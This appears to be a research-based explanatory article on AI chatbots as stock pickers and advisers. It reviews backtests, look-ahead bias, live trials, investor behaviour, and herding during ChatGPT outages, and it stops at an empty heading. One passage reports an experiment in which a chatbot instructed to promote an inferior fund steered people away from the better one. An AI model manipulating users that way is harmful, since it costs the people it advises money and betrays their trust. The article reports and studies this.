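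Asking a second provider's model can reveal some errors that repeating the question to the first model can't, because the two were trained differently. How many it reveals depends on how different the models are. When Chen, Green and colleagues asked for forecasts of the whole US market, the correlation with GPT-4o's forecasts was 0.74 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models also shared a bias, as all of them predicted that recent returns would continue.

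Disagreement is therefore more informative than agreement. If one model recommends buying a stock and another recommends selling it, at least one answer depends on an assumption that the investor can look for and question. If both recommend buying, the stock may be a good investment, or the models may have been trained on the same enthusiastic articles. The comparison is useful only if the second model answers in a new conversation that doesn't include the first answer, because models tend to shift towards opinions in the prompt.

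A second answer is most useful when the question is factual. If two chatbots give different figures for a company's earnings per share, the investor can check the annual report. But no document or additional chatbot can settle whether the stock will beat the market next year.

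## Do the recommended stocks beat the market?

Stocks that language models recommend have often beaten the market, but in most tests the lead mostly or entirely disappears after adjusting for risk. Carlin and colleagues, for example, found no significant advantage when they compared the chatbots' picks with similar stocks. The main exception is a test from 2025 and early 2026, in which the twenty US stocks that a chatbot rated highest each day earned far more than their risks seemed to explain. That test covered about nine months, and prices were rising for most of that time.

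### Trading on headlines

Much of the early optimism came from *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2023), in which GPT-4 classified news headlines about 4,123 US companies as good, bad or neutral for the share price. The latest version covers October 2021 to May 2024. A simulated portfolio bought stocks with good overnight news and bet against those with bad news, starting afresh each day. It earned an average of 0.34% a day before trading costs. Adjusting for the market and other common risks made little difference.

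GPT-4 was best at predicting the first price reaction to overnight headlines. It got the direction right on 93% of days, but the reaction was over before an investor could trade on the headline. The 0.34% comes from the smaller move that followed, as prices kept drifting the same way for another day or two. The drift was strongest for small companies and after bad news.

Trading costs could easily use up this gain. Suppose the portfolio holds $100 of good-news stocks, bets $100 against bad-news stocks and replaces everything daily. Opening and closing both halves takes $400 of trades a day. If each trade costs 0.05% of the amount traded, the daily cost is 20 cents, against a gain of 34 cents. At 0.1%, the cost is 40 cents and the portfolio loses money. Shares in small companies, where the drift was strongest, usually cost more to trade. Lopez-Lira and Tang write that only traders with very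 low costs, such as market makers (firms that constantly quote prices to buyers and sellers), could exploit the pattern.

The strategy also got worse over time. These are its Sharpe ratios:

| Period | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| October to December 2021 | 6.54 |
| 2022 | 3.68 |
| 2023 | 2.33 |
| January to May 2024 | 1.22 |

This would happen if more traders used language models to read the news, because prices would adjust before slower traders could act. Lopez-Lira and Tang call the evidence suggestive, which seems right. A Sharpe ratio measured over three months has a standard error of about 2, so the first figure could be several points too high or too low. Market conditions also changed a lot between 2021 and 2024.

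More recent work found that the signal was very weak in large companies. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, had GPT-5.6 Luna score the tone of headlines about 56 large US companies. The scores had a slight but statistically significant relation to the next day's returns. However, 82% of the top-ranked stocks changed every day, and a cost of 0.027% per trade would have cancelled the gain.

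### When the model already knows what happened

Lopez-Lira and Tang started their test in October 2021 because the training data of the GPT-4 version they used ended in September 2021. Tests on earlier years risk look-ahead bias, because a model trained on text about a price jump can "predict" it from memory, and the result looks the same as a good forecast.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, developed a way to detect this. They give the model only a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and ask whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model can answer "up", "down" or "unknown". With no news in the prompt, any confidence has to come from training. Their measure of recall is the probability that the model assigns to the first two answers:

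Recall = P(up) + P(down)

Kodak is an extreme example. On 28 July 2020 the company announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs, and the next day its share price rose by as much as 318%. When Gao and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B about the stock on 29 July 2020, without mentioning the loan, it gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%. So if the model labels the original headline "good news", that isn't evidence that it can judge a loan announcement.

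The second step is to check whether recall makes the forecasts look better. The researchers fit this equation to many companies and dates:

Actual return = a + b × forecast + c × recall + d × (forecast × recall)

If d is positive, the forecasts are more accurate where the model's recall is higher, which is a sign of look-ahead bias. In the years before Llama's training data ended in December 2023, a headline rated one step better, such as good instead of neutral, was followed by a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. When recall was one standard deviation higher, this difference grew by 0.067 percentage points, or about a third. The model's recall of the date alone, without a headline, also predicted returns.

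A positive d could also arise because the days a model remembers best are often days of dramatic news, when any reader could guess the direction from the headline. Gao and colleagues point out that the effect vanished in 2024, after the training data ended. That supports their explanation, but recall was close to zero for almost every company in 2024, so the regression had very little variation in recall from which to estimate the effect.

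Hiding the company's name only partly solves the problem. A headline about a camera maker that will produce drug ingredients with a government loan still identifies Kodak. Gao and colleagues cite 2025 work by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu in which models still recalled the past when names were hidden or when the models were told to ignore later events.

Hiding names works better when the model is given only numbers. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the names and dates of Chinese stocks with codes and asked ten models to identify them from price data. The best model had the right stock among its five guesses in 10.2% of cases, and no model found both the stock and the approximate date in more than 1.5% of cases.

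Look-ahead errors can also come from the researcher. Wang used 2026 data to test a simple rule that buys a stock after a headline says the company beat forecasts or raised its outlook, and bets against it after a headline says the opposite. When the simulation matched headlines to prices by calendar date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. Many of those headlines had come out after the market closed, so the simulation was trading on them before they were published. With the correct publication times and trades at the next opening price, the same rule lost 0.067% per trade.

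The choice of companies can have the same effect. Wang's 56 stocks are today's large companies, and nobody in January 2020 could have known which companies would be on the list. An equal split among them would have gained 40.1% that year, compared with 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500.

### The best result so far

Chen and Pu (2026), in *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, avoided look-ahead bias by collecting forecasts in real time. From April 2025 to January 2026, they asked a leading US chatbot, which they do not name, about each of the roughly 1,000 large US companies in the Russell 1000 index. They did this every trading day, between the market's close and its next opening. The chatbot searched the web itself and rated each stock from −5 (strong sell) to +5 (strong buy).

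A simulated portfolio bought the twenty highest-rated stocks at the opening price, with more money in larger companies, and updated the list the next morning. It gained about 50% over the period, compared with about 26% for the index. Its alpha, the return left after adjusting for the market, company size, valuation, profitability, investment and momentum, was 0.184% a day, or about 46% a year.

The t-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, was 2.46, above the threshold of about 2 for statistical significance. Dividing the estimate of 0.184% a day by 2.46 gives a standard error of 0.075 percentage points and a 95% range of about 0.04% to 0.33% a day, so the true alpha could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 83% a year. The paper's regression tables show a higher alpha for the same portfolio, 0.334% a day with a t-statistic of 2.96, and Chen and Pu do not explain the difference.

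The advantage came only from the top of the ranking. Alpha fell from 0.188% a day for the ten best-rated stocks to 0.118% for the top hundred, and stocks ranked near 100th had almost none. The chatbot could not identify losers, since the twenty worst-rated stocks did not perform significantly worse than their risks implied. Chen and Pu suggest this is because good news is clear and consistent across websites, while companies disguise bad news and social media users encourage each other to buy after a fall.

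Trading costs don't seem large enough to explain the result. About 57% of the stocks changed each day, so the portfolio sold and bought roughly that share of its value. At Chen and Pu's estimate of 0.016% per trade, this costs about 0.02% a day, a tenth of the alpha. At 0.05% per trade, it would cost about 0.06% a day, or a third of the alpha.

The risk adjustment is a bigger concern. The portfolio's 50% gain over nine months is about 0.21% a day, and the index's 26% gain is about 0.12%, so the portfolio beat the index by about 0.09% a day. The alpha is twice as large, probably mainly because the regression estimated the portfolio's beta at about 0.3 and so attributed little of its gain to the rising market.

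That beta is surprisingly low for this portfolio. Broadcom, Nvidia and Microsoft had the highest average ratings, and the portfolios of similar companies that Carlin and colleagues collected had an average beta of 1.6. The timing of the data may explain the low estimate. Chen and Pu measured returns from one morning's opening price to the next, while standard published market returns run from close to close. If they did not realign the two, the regression would underestimate beta and overestimate alpha. With a beta of 1, alpha would be close to the portfolio's actual lead over the market of 0.09% a day. That is still more than 20% a year, but it might no longer be statistically significant.

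The adjustment also has no factor for technology or AI companies. Micron, Arista Networks and the data-centre supplier Vertiv were among the twenty companies with the highest average ratings. If AI stocks as a group did better than other large, fast-growing companies, the difference would count as alpha, even though an investor could have earned it by buying an AI stock fund.

Chen and Pu still provide the strongest evidence that a chatbot can pick stocks that beat the market. They recorded the forecasts in advance, covered a whole index and used stocks that are easy to trade. They are still collecting data, so the results from autumn 2026 should be a useful test.

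### Ten models trade Chinese stocks

Zhu and colleagues' trading test shows that a high return can be misleading. Ten models traded shares of the 300 large companies in China's CSI 300 index from January 2024 to 10 April 2026, each starting with one million yuan. The models saw only price and volume data, with the names and dates hidden. They paid trading costs of 0.05% on purchases and 0.15% on sales.

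The researchers split each portfolio's return into three parts:

Portfolio return = general market movement + investment styles + stock picking

The second part covers nine styles, such as a preference for volatile stocks or for recent winners. Stock picking is whatever remains.

| Model | Total return | Part from stock picking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.3% | −0.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.3% | −14.9% |
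| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 61.0% | −4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8% | +0.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.3% | −7.4% |
| *CSI 300 index* | *36.9%* | – |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 21.9% | −13.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.3% | −38.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.4% | −43.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | −3.6% | −61.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | −24.2% | −77.8% |

Five models beat the index, but only Claude Opus 4.7 gained anything from stock picking, and its gain of 0.2% over more than two years is practically zero. Qwen3.6-Plus more than doubled the index's return, but all of its gain came from general market movement and investment styles that happened to do well. Buying any stocks with the same characteristics would have produced about the same return.

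The two columns are not exactly comparable because the total return comes from the median run, while the stock-picking figure is an average over all runs. GPT-5.5's average return in the stock-picking calculation was only 36.9%, so some of its runs must have returned far less than the median of 61.3% shown in the table.

Heavy trading probably contributed to the worst results. The bottom four models had a yearly turnover of 73 to 101, compared with 14 to 44 for the others. If a turnover of 100 means replacing the whole portfolio 100 times a year, trading costs alone would take about 20% of its value.

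*AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026) bases the claim in its title on these figures. That claim is too broad, because the models had no news, financial accounts or company names. Zhu and colleagues tested whether models can pick winning stocks from price patterns, which is hard for anyone, whereas Chen and Pu's chatbot could read the web.

### What better prompts and human checks add

In the Spanish test, the results depended heavily on the prompt. The average lead over the IBEX 35 rose from an insignificant 0.35% a month with the simplest prompt to 2.24% with the structured one. It was statistically significant for Gemini and Perplexity but not for ChatGPT or DeepSeek. When people also reviewed the answers and had the chatbots correct their mistakes, the lead was 3.04%.

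These are large numbers for a ten-month test. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk mention no trading costs and don't adjust for beta or style. The index is also an awkward benchmark, because a portfolio that buys five stocks and bets against five others has little exposure to the market as a whole. The comparison makes the portfolio look worse when the market rises and better when it falls.

Hindsight may have influenced the human reviews. The portfolios started on the first trading day of each month, but the reviews could continue after that date. The reviewers used only information from before the cutoff, but they could have seen how prices had moved since. Even a careful reviewer might look harder for mistakes in a high score if the stock had just fallen.

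Human review also did not improve accuracy across the whole index. The chatbots correctly predicted whether a stock would beat the index 57.9% of the time with the structured prompt and 57.1% after human review. The higher return therefore came from the few stocks at the top and bottom of the ranking, and luck affects the return of a few stocks more than it affects an average over 35 companies.

The researchers also added companies' official filings to the prompts. Perplexity with human review and filings did best of about twenty combinations of chatbot, prompt and filings, beating the index by a total of 40.2% over the ten months. An investor could not have known in April 2025 which combination would do best. With human review, the chatbots that received filings beat the index by an average of 2.0% a month, compared with 3.0% without filings, though only the second average includes Gemini.

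### What happens when the market falls

Wang's benchmark is one of the few that include long falls in the market. Six models traded the same 56 US stocks in 2020, in 2022 and from 2 January to 11 November 2026. Once a week they received prices, technical indicators and recent headlines, and they could hold up to ten stocks or keep money in cash. They could not bet on falling prices. Each trade cost at least 0.05%. These are the average returns when company names and dates were hidden:

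| | 2020 | 2022 | 2026, to 11 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.9% | −3.7% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.7% | −8.4% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.9% | −5.3% | 7.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 0.4% | 8.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7.4% | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.6% | −1.6% | −0.6% |
| S&P 500 fund | 17.2% | −18.6% | 12.1% |
| Simple trend-following rule | 67.4% | −5.9% | 19.0% |

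All six models' portfolios beat the market in 2022, and two made a small profit. This doesn't necessarily show skill, because on average the portfolios were only 44% in stocks that year. An investor who put 44% into the S&P 500 fund and kept the rest in cash would have lost about 8%. The portfolios did somewhat better than that, partly because the models avoided fast-growing companies, whose shares fell the most.

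The same caution reduced the models' returns in 2020. At the market's peak on 19 February, they had 69% of their money in stocks. At the low on 23 March they had 14%, and at the end of June, after most of the recovery, only 42%. On average they sold during the crash and bought back late, a mistake human investors often make too.

None of the 91 runs, some of which used real names and dates, had a statistically significant alpha. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% range of −4.7% to 0.1%. When Wang replaced each stock the models bought or sold with a random one from the same industry, the models' choices ranked at the 54th percentile on average, compared with the 50th expected by chance.

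The headlines didn't help either. In a further test, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash earned about as much without headlines as with them, and did not do significantly worse when each company's headlines were replaced with another company's.

Wang used small and medium-sized models, so leading models might do better. The models also chose from 56 heavily traded companies, whose prices adjust to news very quickly. Chen and Pu's chatbot could choose from about 1,000 companies and look for information that a short list of headlines leaves out.

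The 2026 results include only the start of that autumn's market decline. By 20 November, the S&P 500 was more than 10% below its record of 6 October, and the Nasdaq Composite had lost all its gains for the year. Chip companies such as Nvidia, Micron and Broadcom were hit hardest, according to *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* (Troise and Veiga, 2026). No published test appears to cover the whole decline yet.

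The market's fall in October and November would probably have hurt the portfolios that chatbots typically recommend. A portfolio with a beta of 1.6 should lose about 16% when the market falls 10%, and one with 41% in semiconductor companies could easily lose more. Models that almost always recommend buying, as the three in Zhang's study did, would also have given much worse advice then than earlier in the year.

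### Live contests

Real-time trading contests also rule out look-ahead bias. In one, Alpha Arena, the US research lab Nof1 gives several models real money to trade without human help and publishes their gains and losses (Sina, *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？*, 2026).

The organisers of such contests can't rerun the same weeks to see whether the winning model would win again. Wang could do this with past data, and two runs of the same model that differed only in a random setting ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart, so a single season is weak evidence of which model is better.

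Rankings also change from one test to the next. *NextFund* (2026) tracks eight models live on several stock markets. All of them lost money on Chinese shares in the second quarter, and Kimi K2.6 did best. The same model had finished last of ten in Zhu and colleagues' test, also on Chinese shares. The two tests gave the models different information and covered different periods, so an investor would have had no good reason to expect a model to rank the same in both.

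### Why the findings differ

The main tests differ in almost everything that could affect the result:

| Test | Period | Compared with | Trading costs | Adjusted for risk | Long market fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopez-Lira and Tang | Oct 2021 – May 2024 | Zero, since half the portfolio bets on falls | Not included | Yes | 2022 |
| Chen and Pu | Apr 2025 – Jan 2026 | Russell 1000 | Estimated separately | Yes, but beta looks too low | No |
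| Zhu and colleagues | Jan 2024 – Apr 2026 | CSI 300 | 0.05% to buy, 0.15% to sell | Yes | No, only short falls |
| Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk | Apr 2025 – Jan 2026 | IBEX 35 | None mentioned | No | No |
| Wang | 2020, 2022 and Jan – Nov 2026 | S&P 500 fund | At least 0.05% | Yes | 2020 and 2022 |

The two most favourable recent results cover the same ten months, when share prices were mostly rising, led in the US by AI companies. A chatbot that tends to recommend famous technology companies would have done well in that period whether or not it could distinguish good companies from bad ones.

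*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) uses a testing system called FINSABER to extend earlier tests to two decades and more than 100 stocks and funds. The advantages that earlier studies had reported for language models mostly faded over these longer periods and with more companies. This happened even though the models had read about most of those years in training, which should have helped them.

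Short tests are unreliable because share prices vary so much. In Wang's benchmark, the alpha from one year of trading had a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of years, so the time needed for a t-statistic of 2 is roughly:

Years needed = (2 × 7.2% / true alpha)²

A true alpha of 5% a year would take about 8 years to become statistically significant. An alpha of 2%, which would still be very valuable, would take about 52. Most of the models in these studies were replaced within a year. The lack of a significant alpha therefore shows only that any skill the models have is too small to detect in the data so far. Chen and Pu's result is significant after nine months only because the estimated alpha is very large.

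The number of strategies that people try matters as well. A worthless strategy has about a 5% chance of passing the usual test for statistical significance. If researchers try 20 independent worthless strategies, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Researchers can correct for the number of strategies they tried, but not for the number that everyone else tried. Thousands of people are testing chatbots on stocks, and the ones who doubled their money are much more likely to post their results. Someone who sees only those posts can't tell whether a model is unusually good or was just lucky.

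Even a real advantage may not last. If a chatbot finds companies that the market undervalues and many investors buy their shares the next morning, the prices rise until the advantage is gone. Chen and Pu calculated returns as if the portfolio's purchases had no effect on prices. That assumption is reasonable for one investor with a few thousand dollars, but it would not hold if millions of people received the same twenty stock picks before the market opened.

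## What happens when real investors follow the advice?

Investors often act on a chatbot's advice, and the best evidence so far shows that they buy more index funds as a result. This evidence comes from Baldinger's study of customers of Mezzi, a US wealth-management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. The effect on the wider market is much less certain, although small investors seem to trade less when ChatGPT is unavailable.

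### 70,000 answers linked to trades

Baldinger had about 70,000 prompts with the assistant's answers, and could match them to what customers bought and held in all the accounts they had linked to the platform. Gupta, who supervised the work, knows of no earlier study that connects conversations with a language model to actual trades. Baldinger had been an unpaid contractor for Mezzi but has no financial interest in it.

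Customers asked about buying a fund in 3.5% of prompts, but the assistant recommended buying one in 18% of its answers. It most often recommended VTI, a Vanguard fund that holds nearly the whole US stock market.

Within ten trading days, customers acted on 36% of the answers that contained a buy recommendation. This figure doesn't show how many purchases the assistant caused, because some customers would have bought anyway. For example, someone who puts money into VTI every month and asks whether to continue could count as following the advice.

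### Comparing new users with people who hadn't started

To estimate what the assistant changed, Baldinger used the fact that customers began using it at different times. In each period, some had just started and others had not. Economists call this comparison a staggered difference-in-differences design:

Effect = change among new users − change among customers who have not started

Suppose index funds make up 33% of both groups' purchases at first, and that share then rises to 42.6% among new users and 35% among the others. Without the assistant, the new users' share would probably also have risen by 2 points, so the estimated effect is 9.6 − 2 = 7.6 percentage points.

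Baldinger found an effect of the same size. Gupta puts it at about 23% of the average before adoption, which implies that index funds previously made up about a third of purchases. The change appeared in the month customers started using the assistant and was still there nine months later. Their purchases also had lower fees and smaller company-specific price swings.

The main objection is that customers chose when to start using the assistant. Someone who decides in March to sort out their finances might open the assistant and buy an index fund in the same week, without the assistant having influenced the purchase. Before they started, new users' purchases had been moving in parallel with everyone else's, so a slow drift towards index funds can't explain the result, but a sudden decision still could.

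### When the platform changed its instructions

Mezzi's system prompt encouraged specific recommendations in December 2025, but the platform dropped that instruction in January 2026. These changes provided a test that didn't depend on the customers' timing. According to Gupta, the fund share of purchases rose by 8 percentage points while the instruction was in force and fell by 8 points after it was removed. Customers can't see the system prompt, so their own decisions to invest more sensibly are unlikely to explain why their purchases changed with it.

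The size of the effect is harder to estimate. The share of answers with an explicit buy recommendation rose by 15 points in December and fell by 27 points in January. If every recommendation had the same influence, the January change should have moved purchases by about 14 points instead of 8. The time of year may also have affected purchases, because many people sell shares for tax reasons in December or make retirement contributions in January.

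Even so, the two methods have different weaknesses and find effects in the same direction, so it is unlikely that both are wrong in that direction.

### What the investors gained

Baldinger measures the benefit as a reduction in return loss, the expected return that investors give up because their portfolio is poorly diversified. In its simplest form, the calculation compares the portfolio with a diversified one of equal risk:

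Return loss = Sharpe ratio of a diversified portfolio × own volatility − own expected return above the risk-free rate

Suppose a portfolio has a volatility of 20% and an expected return 6.5 percentage points above the risk-free rate. A diversified portfolio with a Sharpe ratio of 0.4 would be expected to earn 0.4 × 20% = 8 points above the risk-free rate at the same volatility, so the return loss is 1.5 points a year.

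Using the assistant reduced this loss by an average of 43 basis points (0.43 percentage points), or $430 a year on $100,000. For customers with less diversified portfolios, the reduction was 101 basis points.

These are expected returns, and the customers' actual returns may have been quite different. Someone who sold chip stocks to buy an index fund in 2025 probably ended the year with less money than if they had kept them, because AI companies led the market, but they also took less risk. 中金在线's *7万次对话实证研究* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, reports Baldinger's caution that the paper is mainly about how persuasive language models are, and less about whether they help people.

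The customers were also unusual. *Mezzi CEO Says AI Wealth Advice Is Driving Real Investment Decisions* (Prior, 2026) reports that they are typically between 40 and 70 and have more than $1 million. A 25-year-old with a free chatbot and a trading app might ask for something very different. Mezzi's chief executive, Manish Jain, told Prior that the recommendations improved risk-adjusted returns by roughly 15%, but he has an obvious interest in the result.

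Nearly two-thirds of affluent Indian investors in an HSBC survey said AI had made them more willing to take calculated risks, according to Business Today's *AI makes 64% of affluent Indians more willing to take investment risks* (2026). PBS News' *When managing your money, take a chatbot's 'confidence' with a grain of* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults in which 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. Pearl.com, which ran that survey, sells professional services. The 19% figure also means little unless we know how many people gained from such advice and how much those who lost money would have lost without it.

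### Why this assistant recommended funds and others recommended chip stocks

In *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, chatbots filled their lists with fashionable technology stocks, although some of these chatbots came from the same companies as the models Mezzi used. Their advice most likely differed from Mezzi's because Carlin and colleagues asked for stocks that would beat an index, while Mezzi's customers often asked about their finances in general. Mezzi's assistant also had access to customers' whole portfolios, so it could detect when someone already had too much money in one company. Jain gives the example of customers who had held Apple or Google for 15 years alongside an S&P 500 fund, which also contains both.

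The part about the question has fairly good support. When Gupta's student looked only at prompts that didn't mention a stock or ticker symbol, about 90% of the assistant's buy recommendations were for funds. The tilt towards funds also appeared across topics and models, and within a single investor's questions. Choukhmane and colleagues found something similar without access to people's accounts. GPT-5.2 mostly recommended diversified funds to people who described their situation in a few sentences, so a model apparently doesn't need access to the portfolio to suggest a fund.

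An open question isn't always enough, though. When Winder and colleagues asked chatbots in 2023 how to invest $10,000, the chatbots recommended putting over half of it into single stocks and actively managed funds. Those models were much older, and the prompt asked for specific products and amounts, so either difference could explain the result.

None of these studies isolates how portfolio data affects a model's recommendations. To test this, researchers would have to send the same model the same question with and without the customer's holdings. They could then ask Mezzi's assistant for stocks that will beat the market and see whether it starts listing chipmakers. Mezzi's system prompt may also favour diversification more than an ordinary chatbot's does, because the company, Jain told Prior, is a fiduciary, legally bound to give advice in the client's best interest.

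### Why people followed the advice

Gupta admits that finance professors have recommended index funds for decades with limited success. He thinks the assistant did better because its advice was personal. Customers were more likely to act on answers that discussed their holdings. Other personal details, such as their preferences, made no detectable difference.

This is an association, so it may overstate the effect of personal advice. A customer who asks "Should I sell half my Apple shares and buy VTI?" will get an answer about their holdings, but was probably already closer to trading than a customer who asks how bonds work and gets a general answer.

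Chatbots can also persuade people to follow bad advice. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) describes an experiment in which 3,700 people chose between two funds that tracked the same index. One fund paid more in every possible outcome. When a chatbot had instructions to promote the worse fund, the share of people who chose the better one fell from 64% to 34%.

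People can also follow advice without learning much from it. For *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and randomly assigned some of them to talk with an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. Most asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally recommended cutting back. The advice changed how people's expectations about inflation affected their planned and actual spending, but left their understanding of economic concepts largely unchanged. If investing works the same way, Mezzi's customers may hold more index funds without knowing why, and a different assistant could talk them out of it.

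### What people ask when they research stocks

Baldinger's customers used an assistant inside a wealth-management service. Ecker, Li and colleagues (2026) studied more than 1.7 million stock-related queries to one of China's largest AI platforms, a more typical setting. Two of the researchers summarise the results in HEC Paris' *Interpreting the Stock Market Depends on How Well You Interact*.

In about 78% of queries, users wanted an interpretation that connected several pieces of information, such as an explanation of why something had happened to a company or a comparison of two firms. They asked for a summary in only 3.3%, although summaries would seem ideal for long company reports. Both queries and media coverage increased when companies published important news, so many people probably heard the news elsewhere and then asked the chatbot what it meant.

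Users' questions became more precise over time. If early answers mentioned a measure such as return on equity (a company's profit divided by its shareholders' capital), users were more likely to use it in later questions. But users who were already heavily active on the platform and referred to financial figures asked more analytical questions, while less engaged users tended to keep asking broad ones. The study can't show whether anyone became a better investor.

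On days when people asked the chatbot more questions about a company, its shares also traded more, and the gap between the prices at which people could buy and sell them was wider. When the chatbot's answers were more positive, the share price tended to do better that day. The researchers don't claim that the answers moved prices. Good news about a company could raise its share price and also make the chatbot's answers more positive, because the chatbot draws on that news.

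### Trading around earnings calls

Looking at what changes when people gain or lose access to a chatbot is a better way to find out whether chatbots influence trading. Chang, Dong, Martin and Zhou studied both cases. They used ChatGPT to score the sentiment of 19 years of earnings calls, then checked whether investors bought after positive calls and sold after negative ones (Koziatek, 2025, *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors*).

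Short sellers, who are mostly professionals, traded in line with these scores long before ChatGPT existed, presumably because they already had software that could analyse the calls. Small investors' trades began to match the scores almost immediately after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the match almost disappeared during ChatGPT outages.

An outage is a useful test because it cuts off access for everyone at once, usually for reasons unrelated to the stock market. Other changes since 2022, such as new trading apps or more financial news on social media, continue when OpenAI's servers fail.

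It is less clear that small investors made more money. In the study, ChatGPT's scores predicted returns better than those of FinBERT, an older language model for financial text that many institutions use. But ChatGPT's training text covers much of the 19-year period, so look-ahead bias could have made its scores more accurate. An investor who reads ChatGPT's scores an hour after the professionals have traded may also be too late to profit.

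### How good advice can still move prices

Even if ChatGPT helps each investor understand an earnings call, it can cause trouble when many investors interpret the call the same way. Small investors make many mistakes, but these mostly cancel out when they are independent. One person buys on a hunch while another sells on a different one, and the price barely moves. If they ask the same chatbot, they may both buy or both sell.

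Even slight coordination makes a large difference. Suppose n investors each buy or sell shares worth the same amount, with equal chances of either. The typical gap between their total purchases and total sales is:

Typical gap = trade size × √(n + n × (n − 1) × correlation)

If 10,000 investors trade $1,000 each and decide independently, the gap between buying and selling is about $100,000. If the correlation between any two decisions is only 0.01, the gap is about $1 million. Nobody in the group would notice a correlation that small, but the market has to absorb ten times as much one-sided trading.

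This is called herding, and it can happen even if the advice is sound. A chatbot might correctly tell everyone that a company's results were good. If a million people then buy at once, the price may rise above what the company is worth, and the last buyers lose money when it falls back. Institutions including the International Monetary Fund and the Bank of England have warned about this.

### What changes when ChatGPT goes down

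*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) looked for herding during 21 full ChatGPT outages that overlapped with US trading hours in 2023 and 2024. It compares each stock in each five-minute interval of an outage with the same stock at the same time of day on the previous five trading days. The sample covers 2,340 stocks that small investors trade often.

| Measure | Change during outages |
|---|---|
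| Small investors' trading volume | −5.6% |
| Number of their trades | −6.3% |
| Gap between buying and selling prices | −2.5% |
| Company-specific volatility | −12.1% |
| Industry-wide volatility | −20.6% |
| Market-wide volatility | −27.5% |

Small investors traded less during ChatGPT outages, which fits the earnings-call study. The other results suggest the market worked better without ChatGPT. Shares were cheaper to trade, and prices were less volatile and moved together less. A single common factor normally explained 17.0% of the variation in stock returns across the market, but only 11.4% during outages. He concludes that ChatGPT turns scattered individual errors into shared ones, which investors can't avoid by holding more stocks.

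The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. If ChatGPT pushed small investors to the same side, their trades should have been more evenly split between buying and selling during outages. The study by He found no significant change in how one-sided the trades were. The balance between purchases and sales did become less steady from moment to moment, which He interprets as a sign that ChatGPT normally coordinates trading, but steadiness is a much less direct measure.

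He also argues that the shared trades were overreactions. In normal times, heavy selling by small investors was followed by a further fall within minutes and a recovery over the next few days. This pattern was weaker during outages, but most of the differences were significant only at the 10% level, a threshold that one in ten comparisons would pass by chance. Heavy buying was not followed by a similar reversal, which fits the theory poorly because the chatbots in several studies nearly always recommended buying.

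A drop of about 6% in small investors' trades also seems too small to reduce market-wide volatility by more than a quarter. Professionals may have been using ChatGPT as well, or the market may have been calmer during some of the outages. Leaving out days with company news or major economic announcements gave similar results, but 21 events are still few, however many stocks each one covers.

He could not see what anyone asked ChatGPT or which investors used it. People could have switched to another chatbot during an outage, which would make the measured effect too small. Switching is easier now than in 2023, so an outage today might have a smaller effect. It wouldn't necessarily make investors' decisions more independent, since models from different providers often make the same recommendations.

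The effect may also depend on where investors encounter AI. Hirshleifer and co-authors' analysis of AI-written investment posts links the posts' sentiment to more informative trading and a narrower gap between buying and selling prices. On the Reddit forum WallStreetBets, AI use tended to rise after surges in buying, and higher volume and volatility followed. Users may have turned to AI because they were already excited about a stock, so AI may not have caused these increases.

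### One fund and one set of instructions

According to Gupta, VTI received 54% of the recommendations from the assistant on Mezzi's platform, although the fund holds only 16% of the assets in its category. Gupta calls this tendency to give everyone the same answer "mode collapse" and worries that it will cause more trouble in finance than elsewhere.

Agreement on VTI is fairly harmless to share prices. Suppose a million people each invest $1,000 on a chatbot's recommendation, for a total of $1 billion. If they all buy VTI, about $100,000 goes into the shares of a company that makes up 0.01% of the US market. If the chatbot instead recommends five stocks, including that company, and people split their money equally among them, $200 million goes into its shares, which would almost certainly make the price jump.

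Choosing VTI over a rival fund affects share prices even less, because funds that track the whole market own nearly the same companies, but it matters a great deal to the rival's business. Choukhmane, quoted by 中金在线, can imagine that in a few years many companies will try to get information about themselves into the models' training data, which could also change the quality of the advice.

The effects could be larger if many people raised or cut the amount they hold in stocks at the same time. If a widely used model became more cautious after an update, millions of people might sell index funds in the same week, which would affect every company in the market. This is still a prediction. The closest evidence is from Mezzi, where a few lines of hidden text in the system prompt shifted customers' purchases by 8 percentage points, but Mezzi is far too small to move the market. Baldinger warns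 that a change of model or provider could also lead customers to worse investments, and they might have no way of knowing about the change.

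## What reduces the biases, and who answers for bad advice?

Several methods reduce particular biases in AI stock advice, but a method that helps one model can make another worse. Responsibility for bad advice depends on who provides it. In the UK, a regulated firm answers for what its AI recommends, while someone who loses money by following a general chatbot's advice has no formal route to compensation.

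### Adjusting a single neuron

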